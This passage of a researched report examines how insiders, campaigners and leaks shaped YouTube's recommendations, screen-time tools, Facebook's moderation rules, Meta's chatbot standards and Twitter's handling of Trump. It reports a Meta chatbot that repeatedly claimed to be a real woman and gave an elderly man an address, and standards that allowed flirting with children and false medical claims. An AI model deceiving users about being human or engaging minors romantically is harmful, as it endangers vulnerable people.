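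Most of these accounts are anonymous, and YouTube disputed what they describe overall. A spokeswoman said that since 2017 the company had used a measure called "responsibility", which included viewer surveys, in its recommendations. A former employee said that fewer than 20 people worked in YouTube's trust and safety unit at the end of 2017. The spokeswoman said the unit had grown significantly but gave no number.

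The idea of leaving a video up without recommending it was also older than Zunger's proposal. Micah Schaffer, who joined in 2006 to write YouTube's policies, recalled that in the site's early years moderators removed videos praising anorexia from recommendations. In 2017 YouTube limited recommendations, comments and sharing for supremacist videos. *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* says this cut views of them by 80 percent on average. By 2018 management had therefore already accepted the method for supremacist videos, but it was still an open question how many other kinds it would cover.

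### What the 70 percent figure measures

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would begin reducing recommendations of "borderline content", meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change would affect less than 1 percent of videos. People could still find these videos by searching, and YouTube might still recommend them to the channel's subscribers. Human evaluators would rate videos, and YouTube would use the ratings to train software to recognise similar ones. The change started with a very small set of videos in the United States.

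That December, in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, YouTube reported a 70 percent average drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. According to a footnote, it compared 28 days in September and October 2019 with the time in January when it first took action. The figure excludes borderline videos that Americans reached in other ways. If they had watched 100 hours of borderline videos, 50 through these recommendations and 50 through searches, subscriptions and links from other sites, a 70 percent drop in the first group alone would reduce the total by 35 percent.

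YouTube measured the results itself and also decided which videos counted as borderline. *YouTube claims its crackdown on borderline content is actually working* (2019) pointed out that the company didn't publish the number of recommendations before and after the crackdown.

Chaslot helped check the claim from outside. For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020), Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid collected more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months, starting each day from the latest videos of more than 1,000 news and information channels. They trained software to recognise conspiracy videos from their titles, descriptions, transcripts and comments. The software was right 78 percent of the time when it labelled a video conspiratorial, and it caught 86 percent of the conspiracy videos in a test set. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across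 Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) cites a separate check from Queensland University of Technology that followed a group of politically extreme channels.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube, June 2019 | US watch time of borderline videos from recommendations | Down more than 50 percent |
| YouTube, December 2019 | The same, from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to | Down 70 percent |
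| Faddoul and colleagues | Conspiracy videos as a share of recommendations | Almost 10 percent in late 2018; 3 percent at the lowest point, around June 2019 |
| Faddoul and colleagues | The same, giving more weight to recommendations beside popular videos | 40 percent lower in early 2020 than when YouTube announced the change |
| Queensland University of Technology, in Buntain and colleagues | Politically extreme channels' share of recommendations | 7.8 percent in early February 2019; 0.4 percent after 15 February |

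These results are compatible, since watch time and the number of recommendations are different measures. All of them suggest that YouTube changed its system. Chaslot had a stake in the subject, but he had more reason to find that YouTube had failed than succeeded. The drop may still look larger than it was. Conspiracy recommendations had risen sharply at the end of 2018, so YouTube was comparing its results with an unusually bad month.

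The weighted figure had also been lower in May 2019 and then gradually rose again. Faddoul and colleagues suggest that video makers may have learned to avoid the filter, software may have replaced manual work, or YouTube may have relaxed its criteria. Ten channels that had once supplied more than a fifth of the conspiracy recommendations nearly vanished from the sample. Five others, including Fox News and Science Channel, went from under 0.5 percent of the conspiracy recommendations to 25 percent. YouTube seems to have been judging channels more than individual videos.

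Buntain and colleagues found that people gradually shared fewer of the known conspiracy videos on Twitter and Reddit after YouTube's announcement. On Reddit, however, they shared more videos overall from channels that specialise in conspiracies.

### Who moved YouTube

Zunger's proposal is the closest match to what YouTube did in January 2019, and Bloomberg wrote that the company "followed" his advice. But the company had refused that advice more than two years earlier, and YouTube's posts about the change credit neither him nor Chaslot. As an employee, Chaslot had asked for more varied recommendations, and as a campaigner he wanted YouTube to publish its data. The January change included neither. EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation*, a friendly profile, says AlgoTransparency had an "enormous impact" but that its effect on the platforms is harder to judge.

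The press was also putting pressure on YouTube. Nicas (2018), in *How YouTube Drives People to the Internet's Darkest Corners*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that recommendations often led to divisive or false videos. Kelleher (2019), in *Up Next*, noted that YouTube's announcement came one day after a BuzzFeed feature on the same problem. YouTube could hardly have set up a system of trained evaluators in a day, so the feature could have affected the timing of the announcement but is unlikely to have affected the system itself. Press coverage is more likely to have influenced YouTube's decision a month later, when it put some anti-vaccine videos into the new category after a spate of articles about them.

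Legislators had also taken an interest. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, had written to Google that the recommendation system seemed "particularly susceptible to foreign influence". Pressure from advertisers explains less of this change. Advertisers were boycotting YouTube in 2017, when it barred thousands of channels from carrying ads or removed them from the site. But an advertiser mainly cares which videos its ads appear on, and YouTube can fix that without changing recommendations.

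For both men, the evidence shows only that the change came after they acted. Chaslot probably contributed, because he gave reporters numbers on a system that outsiders otherwise couldn't see, and reporters were one of the main sources of pressure. The employees who designed the new system may well deserve more credit than either of them, but their names aren't public.

### Harris's slides

Harris joined Google in 2011, when it bought his start-up, and worked on Gmail. In 2013 he made a 144-slide presentation called "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention". It argued that a few designers at Google, Apple and Facebook had enormous influence over how millions of people spend their attention, and a responsibility to use that influence well. Harris (2017) says in *Questioning What You Do* that he expected to be fired for it. He sent it to about 10 people. The next morning 150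 colleagues had it open at once, and later that day 450 did.

More than 5,000 employees eventually saw the slides, including Larry Page, then the chief executive, according to Bianca Bosker's 2016 profile for the Atlantic, *The Binge Breaker*. An executive gave Harris a job studying ethical design, and he stayed for about three more years, but he says he ran into "inertia". Teams had product plans to follow, and they put fixing broken tools ahead of rethinking whole services. Chris Messina, then a designer at Google, remembered "a lot of head nods, and then people go back to work".

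Harris left at the end of 2015 to campaign under the name Time Well Spent. He wanted companies to stop measuring success by the time people spent on their products. He also had smaller ideas, such as an inbox that prompts you to choose how long to spend on email, or a phone that alerts you when you have unlocked it for the 14th time in an hour.

### From a slogan to screen-time tools

On 4 January 2018 Zuckerberg promised to make sure "that time spent on Facebook is time well spent", according to DW's *Zuckerberg makes 'fixing' Facebook a personal goal* (2018). He used the phrase again a week later. Joe Edelman, who says he coined it with Harris about five years earlier, replied with essays on how Facebook would have to change its design. Newton (2018) wrote in *'Time well spent' is shaping up to be tech's next big debate* that Facebook had "co-opted" the idea. Zuckerberg used the phrase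 to mean that research should show people valuing their time on the site, while Harris wanted companies to stop relying on counts of comments and shares, which Facebook's new ranking formula rewarded.

The phrase almost certainly came from the campaign, but adopting a slogan isn't a change of policy. It also cost Facebook little. Zuckerberg told investors that time people spent interacting was more profitable than time they spent passively watching or reading (WGBH, 2018).

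The screen-time tools were a modest but real change to products. Apple (2018) announced Screen Time for the iPhone on 4 June. In August Google released a version of Android with app time limits, a dashboard that counted unlocks and notifications, and a bedtime mode called Wind Down, which it describes in *Technology for today's world*. Facebook and Instagram announced time-tracking tools the same month.

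Google's dashboard looks a lot like what Harris had been describing in 2016. *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*, from the website that published his slides, says they "kicked off" the company's work on the subject. That is an outsider's judgement, but the slides had circulated widely at Google and the company had paid Harris to develop the ideas, so it is fair to grade his influence as contributory. The case that he influenced Apple is weaker. Two shareholders, Jana Partners and the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS, had asked Apple in an open letter that January for better tools to limit children's phone use. Three rival companies also released similar features within about three months of each other, which suggests that they were responding to public criticism they all faced. Harris had helped to create that criticism, but only after he had left Google.

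It is hard to tell from the companies' own numbers whether the tools changed behaviour. Google said in *Find your balance with new Digital Wellbeing tools* (2019) that people who used Wind Down spent 27 percent less time on their phones at night, and that app timers helped people keep to their goals more than 90 percent of the time. But people who switch on a bedtime mode already want to use their phones less, and Google gave no comparison with similar people who lacked the feature. Users also choose their own limits, so someone who usually spends an hour on an app can set a two-hour limit and keep to it every day.

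The incentives changed little. According to Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* (2018), Harris believed that a company that depends on advertising will always want more of people's time. A dashboard also leaves it to users to stop, and he had complained in 2016 that they were up against "a thousand people on the other side of the screen". The feature put less of Apple's revenue at risk than Facebook's, because Apple makes most of its money from selling devices and many of the minutes its customers saved would have gone to other companies' apps.

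## Leaked rulebooks: Facebook's moderation guidelines and Meta's chatbot standards

Chaslot had no internal documents, so he had to work out what YouTube was doing from the outside. In 2017 and again in 2025, reporters obtained the internal rules that Facebook, and later Meta, told staff and contractors to apply. Neither news organisation named its source, who could have been a safety employee, a contractor, an engineer or anyone else with access. The two leaks are therefore good evidence of what disclosure can do, but weak evidence about safety staff in particular.

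### What Facebook's moderators worked from

In May 2017 the Guardian published parts of more than 100 training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts that Facebook had given its moderators within the previous year. According to The Irish Times' *Facebook’s secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*, a reprint of the Guardian's main story, moderators often had about ten seconds to decide. Many thought the rules were inconsistent, and found those on sexual content the most confusing. One unnamed source complained that Facebook had grown too big, too quickly, to control its content. It is not known whether that person supplied any of the files.

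The rules on violent threats got much of the attention. Moderators were to delete a call to shoot Donald Trump, because heads of state were a protected category. They could leave up advice on how to break a woman's neck, because Facebook didn't regard it as a credible threat. According to the documents, people often use violent language to vent frustration, so moderators should treat it as a threat only if it is specific.

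Facebook also gave reasons for other rules. Photos and videos of non-sexual child abuse could stay up unless someone had shared them with sadism or celebration, because a viewer might identify the child and help with a rescue. Moderators were to mark the videos as disturbing but take no action on the photos. People could livestream attempts to harm themselves because Facebook didn't want to "censor or punish people in distress". The reason for allowing sexual activity in handmade art but not in digital art is less clear.

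Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, replied that almost two billion users would never agree on what to allow, and that there would be grey areas wherever the company drew the line. Facebook defended its rule on images of child abuse, and the article doesn't mention the company withdrawing any rules.

### Why Facebook published its rules

Eleven months later Facebook published the guidelines itself. *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (Bickert, 2018) gives the company's two reasons: people would understand where it drew the line, and outside experts would find it easier to suggest improvements. Facebook also began to let users appeal when it removed a single post for nudity or sexual activity, hate speech or graphic violence. Until then they could appeal only the removal of a whole profile, Page or group.

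Neither of Bickert's reasons refers to the leak, so the order of events has to do much of the work.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2016 | Facebook removes a famous Vietnam War photograph, then restores it after protests |
| May 2017 | The Guardian publishes the moderators' guidelines |
| Autumn 2017 | Facebook starts to discuss publishing them, according to Bickert |
| March 2018 | The Cambridge Analytica scandal breaks |
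| April 2018 | Zuckerberg testifies to Congress; on the 24th Facebook publishes the guidelines |

Cheddar's *Facebook wants to be more transparent with its content policy* lists Cambridge Analytica among the reasons Facebook needed to regain public trust. But in the Daily Herald's *Facebook finally explains why it bans some content, in 27 pages*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, Bickert said the discussions had started the previous autumn and had nothing to do with the scandal. She had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, a new appeals process needs software and reviewers, and Facebook would have struggled to arrange both in the five weeks or so between the scandal and the launch. The scandal could more easily have affected the launch date. Members of Congress had just questioned Zuckerberg about claims that Facebook censored conservatives, according to WHYY's *Facebook updates community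 standards, expands appeals process*, and he badly needed something to show them.

If the plan did exist by autumn 2017, several outside pressures could have prompted it. Klonick, a legal scholar who wrote about Facebook's rules in the Yale Law Journal in 2020, thinks bad press arguably influenced them more than any other outside pressure. She singles out the 2016 row over the photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack. Facebook told her it realised afterwards that it needed new rules for images it would normally ban. The files leaked in 2017 already contained an exception for newsworthy pictures, so the company had begun to revise its rules before the Guardian wrote about them. Germany also passed a law in September 2017 that forced platforms to remove clearly illegal posts quickly, which gave Facebook another reason to think about how it explained its decisions.

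The leak fits the dates at least as well as any of these. It also weakened the main argument for secrecy, that people who knew the rules would find ways around them, because a newspaper had already printed large parts of the guidelines. CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018) likewise connects the release to the debate that the Guardian had started. The leak probably contributed, but no executive or internal document credits it, so the evidence shows only that Facebook published its guidelines afterwards. The appeals are a different matter because they deal with moderators who misapply a rule, which was the complaint about the photograph and about activists whose posts had disappeared.

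Publishing the rules didn't change them, and Bickert wrote that the standards had "long been in place". One published test for a credible threat required a target and at least two of location, timing and method. The same reasoning had allowed the advice about breaking a neck, which describes a method but gives no place or time. Facebook kept its guidelines on terrorism secret, according to Verdict.

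The appeals changed what happened to users. Klonick's figures suggest they were not the "empty gesture" that WHYY had warned they might be if the second reviewer worked under the same conditions as the first. From April to September 2019, Facebook removed 4.28 billion items, not counting fake accounts. Users appealed 40.9 million of these removals and got 10.1 million items back, about a quarter of those they appealed. Of the items it had removed as hate speech, Facebook restored 169,700 after an appeal in the third quarter and only 2,200 without one, so it would probably never have found most of those mistakes by itself.

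### The chatbot standards

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published two articles by Jeff Horwitz, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints. One was about an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined what staff and contractors should accept from a chatbot when they built and trained Meta's AI products. Horwitz told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that an acceptable answer didn't have to be good, only tolerable enough that nobody would adjust the model because of it. When Hendrix asked where the document came from, Horwitz described what Meta used it for but didn't say who had supplied it.

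The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to tell a child that he or she was attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A chatbot could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could make up a story that a living member of the British royal family had a disease, as long as it added that the story was untrue. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

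The other article was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had suffered a stroke. A Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to meet it and died three days later. The standards didn't prohibit chatbots from claiming to be human or proposing a meeting.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Meta therefore made the correction within two weeks, before the public had seen the document. Because the company itself linked the removal to the reporter's questions, the change can be attributed directly to them, and the leak made them possible.

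Stone's explanation that this was a mistake is hard to accept in full. Somebody wrote sample answers and set an age below which a particular kind of description became unacceptable, which looks like a considered decision. But senior people may have approved the 200-page document without noticing these examples.

### From the deletion to the limits of 2026

Politicians reacted quickly. On 15 August Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation. He asked Zuckerberg for every draft and version of the standards, and for records showing who had decided to delete the passages, when and why (Hawley, 2025). Ten days later 44 state attorneys general warned Meta and 12 other AI companies that they would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children (Tennessee Attorney General, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory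 AI*, 2025). In September Senator Edward Markey asked Meta how examples got into the document, who approved them, and whether the staff who test the chatbots for dangerous behaviour could see the document (Markey, 2025).

At the end of August Meta announced interim rules for teenagers, covered in The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025). It would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or have romantic conversations with them. The self-harm rule went beyond the earlier deletion, since the leaked passages about children concerned romance. The leak very likely contributed to the change, alongside the senators, the attorneys general and a lawsuit against Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide.

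In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, chatbots with invented personas, while it built a new version. Teenagers could still use its general assistant, Meta AI. In July the company said it would alert parents if a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). In October it brought parental supervision to the Meta AI app worldwide, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). Parents can see which topics their children ask about but can't read the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026).

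The leak can explain less of Meta's later measures, because by 2026 the company was also fighting child-safety cases, including one in New Mexico that led to court-ordered limits on its chatbots. In August it agreed to sweeping changes for minors, which Wilkins (2026) describes in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*.

### Why Meta deleted one rule so quickly

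The Wall Street Journal had already found that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with teenagers, yet the rule allowing romantic talk was still there when Reuters asked about it. A company can explain bad output as a malfunction, but not a written rule that its own departments approved. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, drew this distinction when he said that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that it was another thing for a company's leaders to adopt guidelines that authorised grooming.

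A rule is also much easier to judge than research. Facebook could argue about what the studies that Haugen disclosed in 2021 meant, but people need no expertise to decide whether a chatbot should flirt with an eight-year-old. And Meta had little revenue to lose by deleting the rule and withdrawing one kind of conversation from children, because, as Horwitz told Hendrix, it was still unclear how digital companions would make much money.

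Facebook's 2017 rules were as authentic as Meta's chatbot standards and mostly as short, but the company kept defending them. Reasonable people could disagree about the 2017 rules, unlike the chatbot standards. A stricter rule on threats would have required moderators, deciding in seconds, to delete a vast number of angry posts by people who meant no harm.

In November and December 2025, Horwitz used other internal documents to report on fraudulent advertising at Meta, a problem that would be expensive to fix. The company had estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent, or nearly $8 billion based on 2024 sales. It had decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone said the documents gave "a selective view", and disputed that acting only when forced was company policy. An employee had been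 circulating a weekly report on the advertiser with the most complaints about scams, and Reuters found that two of five accounts named in one report were still active more than six months later. Meta made one small correction, taking those two down after the reporter pointed them out.

### What the deletion left in place

| Subject in the chatbot standards | Position when Reuters published |
| --- | --- |
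| Romantic talk and role-play with children | Permission deleted |
| Romantic role-play with adults | Still allowed |
| False medical information | Still allowed |
| Demeaning statements about race | Still allowed; Meta had no comment |
| Chatbots claiming to be human | No restriction |

The false medical information included telling someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. The parts most relevant to Wongbandue's death were the permission to flirt with adults and the lack of any rule against claiming to be human, and the deletion changed neither. In a footnote to their letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025), the attorneys general left false content and demeaning statements for another time. Political pressure may even have pushed against stricter rules on race, since Meta had recently hired a right-wing activist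 to address complaints about "woke AI", according to The Decoder.

The standards were instructions for people judging a chatbot's answers, so deleting a sentence from them would affect a chatbot only after staff had used the new version in training or built a filter around it. Stone said Meta already banned such conversations but conceded that it had enforced the ban inconsistently.

The reasons for writing permissive rules also remained. Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Reuters that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said Zuckerberg had scolded product managers in 2024 for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta didn't comment on this. If the account is right, safety staff who objected to the romance rule would have been arguing against the chief executive's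 stated wishes, and would face the same problem with later permissive rules.

Outsiders couldn't easily check the correction, because Meta refused to give Reuters the revised chatbot standards in 2025. Facebook had promised in 2018 to create a searchable archive so people could follow changes to its moderation rules. Willison (2025), a software developer, found the leaked chatbot document grim but called such rulebooks some of the best documentation of how an AI system should behave, and wanted AI labs to be more open about them.

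## Twitter: the Trump ban, the rule that was not adopted, and what the new owner undid

Reporters got Meta to delete a rule that its departments had approved. In late 2020, by contrast, Twitter's safety staff had written a rule but couldn't get management to approve it.

Most of the inside account comes from Anika Collier Navaroli, a lawyer and, according to The Signals Network's *Whistleblower to Congress*, the most senior expert on Twitter's US safety policy team. The team wrote the rules on violence, abuse and privacy and advised on the hardest cases. In May 2022 she testified under oath to the House committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol. The January 6th Committee's *Deposition of J. Smith* (2022) conceals her name, but she later told the same story publicly. The January 6th Committee's *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023) gives more detail.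 It is a 122-page staff draft that the committee left out of its final report, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Science of Social Media's Role in January 6*. Both documents rely heavily on employees who were overruled by Del Harvey, the vice president for trust and safety, and her views come mostly from their recollections.

### A rule against coded threats

In a presidential debate in September 2020, Donald Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by". Staff feared that he would say similar things on Twitter and that the existing rules on incitement wouldn't cover them. The company's lawyers asked the safety policy team to work on the problem, and it drafted a rule against "coded incitement to violence". The rule would have worked in three steps:

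1. Simple software would search for phrases such as "locked and loaded", "stand back and stand by" and "civil war".
2. Safety policy staff would read each tweet in context and leave up commentary and analysis.
3. If a tweet broke the rule, its author would have to delete it but would not get a strike, the kind of penalty that can add up to a permanent suspension. Staff thought it unfair to give people strikes under a rule that Twitter hadn't published.

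In early November the software collected more than 500 tweets. A team that normally reviewed about five tweets a day went through them and judged most to be violations. Navaroli took the results to Harvey (on 9 November, according to the committee's memo) and asked to remove the tweets. Navaroli recalls warning her that "people are going to start shooting each other".

Harvey replied that somebody who was "locked and loaded" might be at home, ready to defend themselves. Navaroli had read perhaps hundreds of the tweets and had seen none that fit that description. Her team routinely wrote exceptions into its rules, so Harvey could have asked for one covering self-defence. Instead, Harvey told the team not to remove the tweets and to rely on broader guidance about post-election protests.

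That guidance included a small part of the draft. Under it, moderators were to treat some uses of "locked and loaded" and "standing by" as breaches of an existing rule against wishing harm on people. Twitter's rule was narrower than the one its staff wanted, omitting "1776", "revolution" and "Civil War part 2", but it carried a harsher penalty, a strike. Navaroli kept asking what to do about the other tweets, until her manager answered that Twitter had no policy on coded incitement, "full stop".

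According to a timeline Twitter's lawyers gave the committee, the company introduced automated measures on 10 November to detect phrases including "civil war" and "locked and loaded", but Navaroli knew of no such measures. Another team could have run them without telling hers, but the measures wouldn't have allowed her to remove anything.

### Management's reasons

Staff thought Harvey was afraid of being accused of bias against conservatives, since the rule would mostly have affected Trump's supporters. Navaroli called this her "theory", and she had some evidence for it. A few months earlier, Harvey had approved detailed guidance on violent language around the Black Lives Matter protests. She had also overruled the team when Trump told several congresswomen of colour to go back where they came from, although Twitter's internal guidance gave almost those words as an example of abuse. In her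 own assessment, Harvey argued that he might have meant they should go and learn lessons to bring home.

The committee's investigators expected to find that platforms were protecting their profits. They write in Just Security's *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation* that they found little direct evidence of this around the 2020 election and that resistance was more often political. Navaroli thought both motives mattered, because Trump brought Twitter traffic and prestige. No document from Harvey gives either as her reason.

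Bad management also explains part of it. Twitter had fired the global head of Navaroli's team that summer and left the post empty. Her manager was new, had no background in policy and often missed meetings. When investigators asked whether the team's concerns had failed to reach Harvey or Harvey had disagreed with them, Navaroli answered, "All of the above." Twitter was also rewriting its public rules on incitement, with an update due in January. That was a good reason not to publish another rule in November, but Twitter often gave moderators unpublished instructions for protests and could have done so here.

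Navaroli also argued against some removals. In spring 2020 Twitter was taking down calls to protest against pandemic restrictions. She argued internally for several weeks that people had a right to assemble, and by her account management eventually gave in without announcing the change. In December 2020 she was involved in a decision to keep the hashtag "civil war" out of Twitter's trending topics.

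### What the rule could have done

On 19 December Trump announced a protest in Washington on 6 January and wrote, "Be there, will be wild!" Navaroli's team found nothing in the tweet itself that broke a rule, and she told the committee that the draft wouldn't have changed that. The draft was meant for the replies, some of which came from people who said they were armed and ready for civil war on that date.

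Ten days later she wrote to a senior colleague that she had been "waving a red flag" about extreme violence and didn't know what else to do. On 5 January she raised the draft again at a team meeting. Her manager was away after a death in the family. The supervisor on duty, who was based in Ireland, repeated the self-defence argument and told staff not to remove the tweets. The supervisor said that after she went to bed, staff should ask another manager, who had been at Twitter for about a month and wasn't trained in the rules.

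Navaroli believes the rule could have made the attack smaller, but she told the committee she couldn't say that her team would have prevented it. Her caution seems reasonable. Removing hundreds or thousands of replies might have made violence look less popular, but Trump's announcement would have stayed up. Much of the practical planning also took place on other sites, including TheDonald.win, where users shared maps of the tunnels under the Capitol.

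### 6 January

Overnight, Navaroli's manager had permanently suspended a user under the supposedly non-existent rule, for posts that looked like jokes to Navaroli. Later that day the manager came back from a leadership meeting with instructions to "stop the insurrection" and to find a reason to suspend Trump permanently. Navaroli thought this happened at about 1:30 p.m. in Washington, before the crowd broke into the Capitol, but the committee's memo places it after the breach.

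Navaroli asked a manager how serious a post had to be before she could remove it, and the manager shrugged. She then set the threshold herself, using a tweet that showed a fallen barricade and called people to that entrance. She and two colleagues turned the November draft into instructions, lawyers reviewed them, and moderators around the world had them in less than two hours. Meanwhile, her team searched by hand for violent tweets, some of which had been up for months.

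Trump attacked Vice President Mike Pence in a tweet at 2:24 p.m., and Twitter added a warning label four minutes later. At 6:01 p.m. he told the rioters to go home "with love & in peace" and to remember the day forever. About 26 minutes later Twitter required him to delete three tweets and locked his account for 12 hours. According to Navaroli, Twitter had never made him delete a tweet before.

The instruction to find grounds for a permanent ban had puzzled her. She told her manager that Trump wasn't saying anything new. She still sketched an argument that his posts were no longer in the public interest, and a colleague took it to other meetings, but she doesn't know whether anyone used it.

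### 8 January

The times below are Washington time, mostly from a record that Navaroli discussed with the committee.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Morning | Trump tweets that his voters will have a "GIANT VOICE", then that he won't attend the inauguration. Safety staff find no violation |
| Around noon | Staff discuss a written assessment requested by Yoel Roth, the head of site integrity. The first draft advises against suspension |
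| 1:50 p.m. | They submit a second version, which recommends permanent suspension |
| 2:00 p.m. | Harvey and Roth question the recommendation |
| About 4:00 p.m. | They meet again, and the head of legal adds to the document |
| Early evening | Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, asks Harvey for edits |
| 6:21 p.m. | Harvey tells staff that Twitter will suspend Trump permanently |

Critics of the ban have emphasized the first assessment. The Federalist's *How the Twitter Files Undermine the J6 Report* (2023) quotes Navaroli telling colleagues that morning that she saw no "clear or coded incitement" in Trump's tweet. A few hours later her team recommended banning him in a second assessment, which applied a different rule, against glorifying violence, and considered how people were responding. Users replying to the tweet about the inauguration were calling for armed action on 17 January in the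 same language they had used before the riot.

That is a real reason to change a recommendation, but it also shows how much discretion the rules allowed. Navaroli said that nearly every case her team saw could go either way. The critics' best evidence is from 6 January, when a manager asked for a reason to ban Trump before anyone had identified one. But by 8 January, Navaroli didn't expect a ban, and the executives were resisting her recommendation.

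At the 2 p.m. meeting Harvey said reasonable minds could differ and suggested letting Trump tweet again to see what happened. Navaroli replied that Twitter had just tried that, and asked if Harvey wanted "more blood on your hands". Harvey asked for evidence of a second attack. Navaroli's team collected tweets about 17 January and added them to the document, which then went to Dorsey and Vijaya Gadde, the chief legal officer. Navaroli expected them to refuse and had already finished work for the day when the decision came.

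### Staff, the riot or other platforms

More than 300 employees had also signed a letter to the company's leaders, The Washington Post reported that day. They asked for a permanent ban, a clear account of how Twitter had made its decisions about Trump's tweets, and an independent investigation into its role in the attack. The company granted only the first request. Outside lawyers later reviewed what had happened, but the safety policy staff they interviewed never saw the result. One team member asked for an internal review seven times between February and July 2021.

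The riot was the main reason for the ban. Management had rejected or ignored similar warnings from Navaroli in November, in December and on 5 January, but it listened to her two days after people died at the Capitol. She gave the same explanation, telling the committee that Twitter's leaders didn't want to be responsible for a second attack.

Her team's work also contributed. Twitter's public notice cited the rule that the second assessment had applied and mentioned plans for an attack on 17 January, the evidence Harvey had sent staff to find. Without that assessment, the executives might well have waited for Trump's next tweet. There is less evidence that the letter influenced the decision. It put the demand in front of Dorsey, but nothing in the committee's account of the 8 January meetings connects it to the ban.

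Other platforms influenced the decision less visibly. Facebook's indefinite block of Trump on 7 January made a ban easier to defend. The following week Dorsey wrote that he didn't think the companies had coordinated, and that they had probably reached their own conclusions or been emboldened by one another. He called the ban the right decision for Twitter but worried about the precedent.

### Two disclosures in 2022

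In July 2022 the committee played Navaroli's testimony in public without naming her, and that October it showed her on video under her own name, according to ABC News' *Former Twitter employee Anika Collier Navaroli video testimony shown* (2022). Twitter said it had taken unprecedented steps to prepare for threats around the election. The company didn't publish a coded-incitement rule in response, and Congress passed no law based on her evidence.

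She testified again in February 2023, at a House hearing about Twitter's earlier decision to restrict a newspaper story on the laptop of Joe Biden's son. In *Written Testimony of Anika Collier Navaroli*, Navaroli (2023) said she had played no part in that decision and that the committee should be asking why Twitter failed to act before the riot. Turley (2023), in *Free Speech for Whom?*, used the hearing to criticize her, calling her "nuanced" standard for removing speech chilling. Her disclosures made the internal argument public, but only long after the decisions she wanted to change.

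Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020, after intruders took over the accounts of politicians and celebrities. Twitter fired him in January 2022. That July he sent complaints about its security to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Justice Department and the FTC, and the press published them in August. He alleged that about half of Twitter's employees had access to its live systems and users' data, that executives had misled regulators and the board about security, and that India's government had forced the company to hire one of its agents. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and called his account a false narrative.

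He testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 September, less than a month after the story broke. He said the FTC was not equipped to oversee companies this large and let them assess their own compliance. Senators from both parties took him seriously, but when Twitter's sale closed six weeks later, no regulator had announced a penalty based on his allegations.

Twitter had been under an FTC security order since 2011. In May 2022, it agreed to pay $150 million and accept a stricter order because it had used phone numbers and email addresses collected for account security to target advertising. Zatko filed his complaints two months later, so they did not lead to the fine or the stricter order, but his allegations gave the FTC more reason to check whether Twitter was complying.

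Zatko had advantages that Navaroli lacked. He was a senior executive, he brought documents, and several agencies already had authority over the conduct he described. No US regulator could have ordered Twitter to adopt her rule, because American law leaves most decisions about lawful speech to the platforms.

### What Musk undid

Before he bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, Elon Musk had said he would lift Trump's ban. He fired Gadde and other top executives that night. The next day he promised a council with diverse views would meet before the company restored any major account. Three weeks later he instead asked Twitter users to vote. Just under 52 percent of some 15 million votes favoured Trump's return, and Musk restored the account on 19 November. A broader amnesty for suspended users followed.

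The ban had lasted 22 months. In 2025 the company, by then called X, reportedly paid about $10 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the ban.

According to Navaroli, Roth had doubted the case for a ban on 8 January. He was running trust and safety when Musk arrived. He stayed for two weeks and publicly defended the company's moderation while it laid off about half its workforce, then resigned on 10 November. He explained in a New York Times article that a company has little need for a team that develops policy from principles if its owner sets policy by decree. He expected advertisers, regulators and the Apple and Google app stores to restrain Musk more than employees could.

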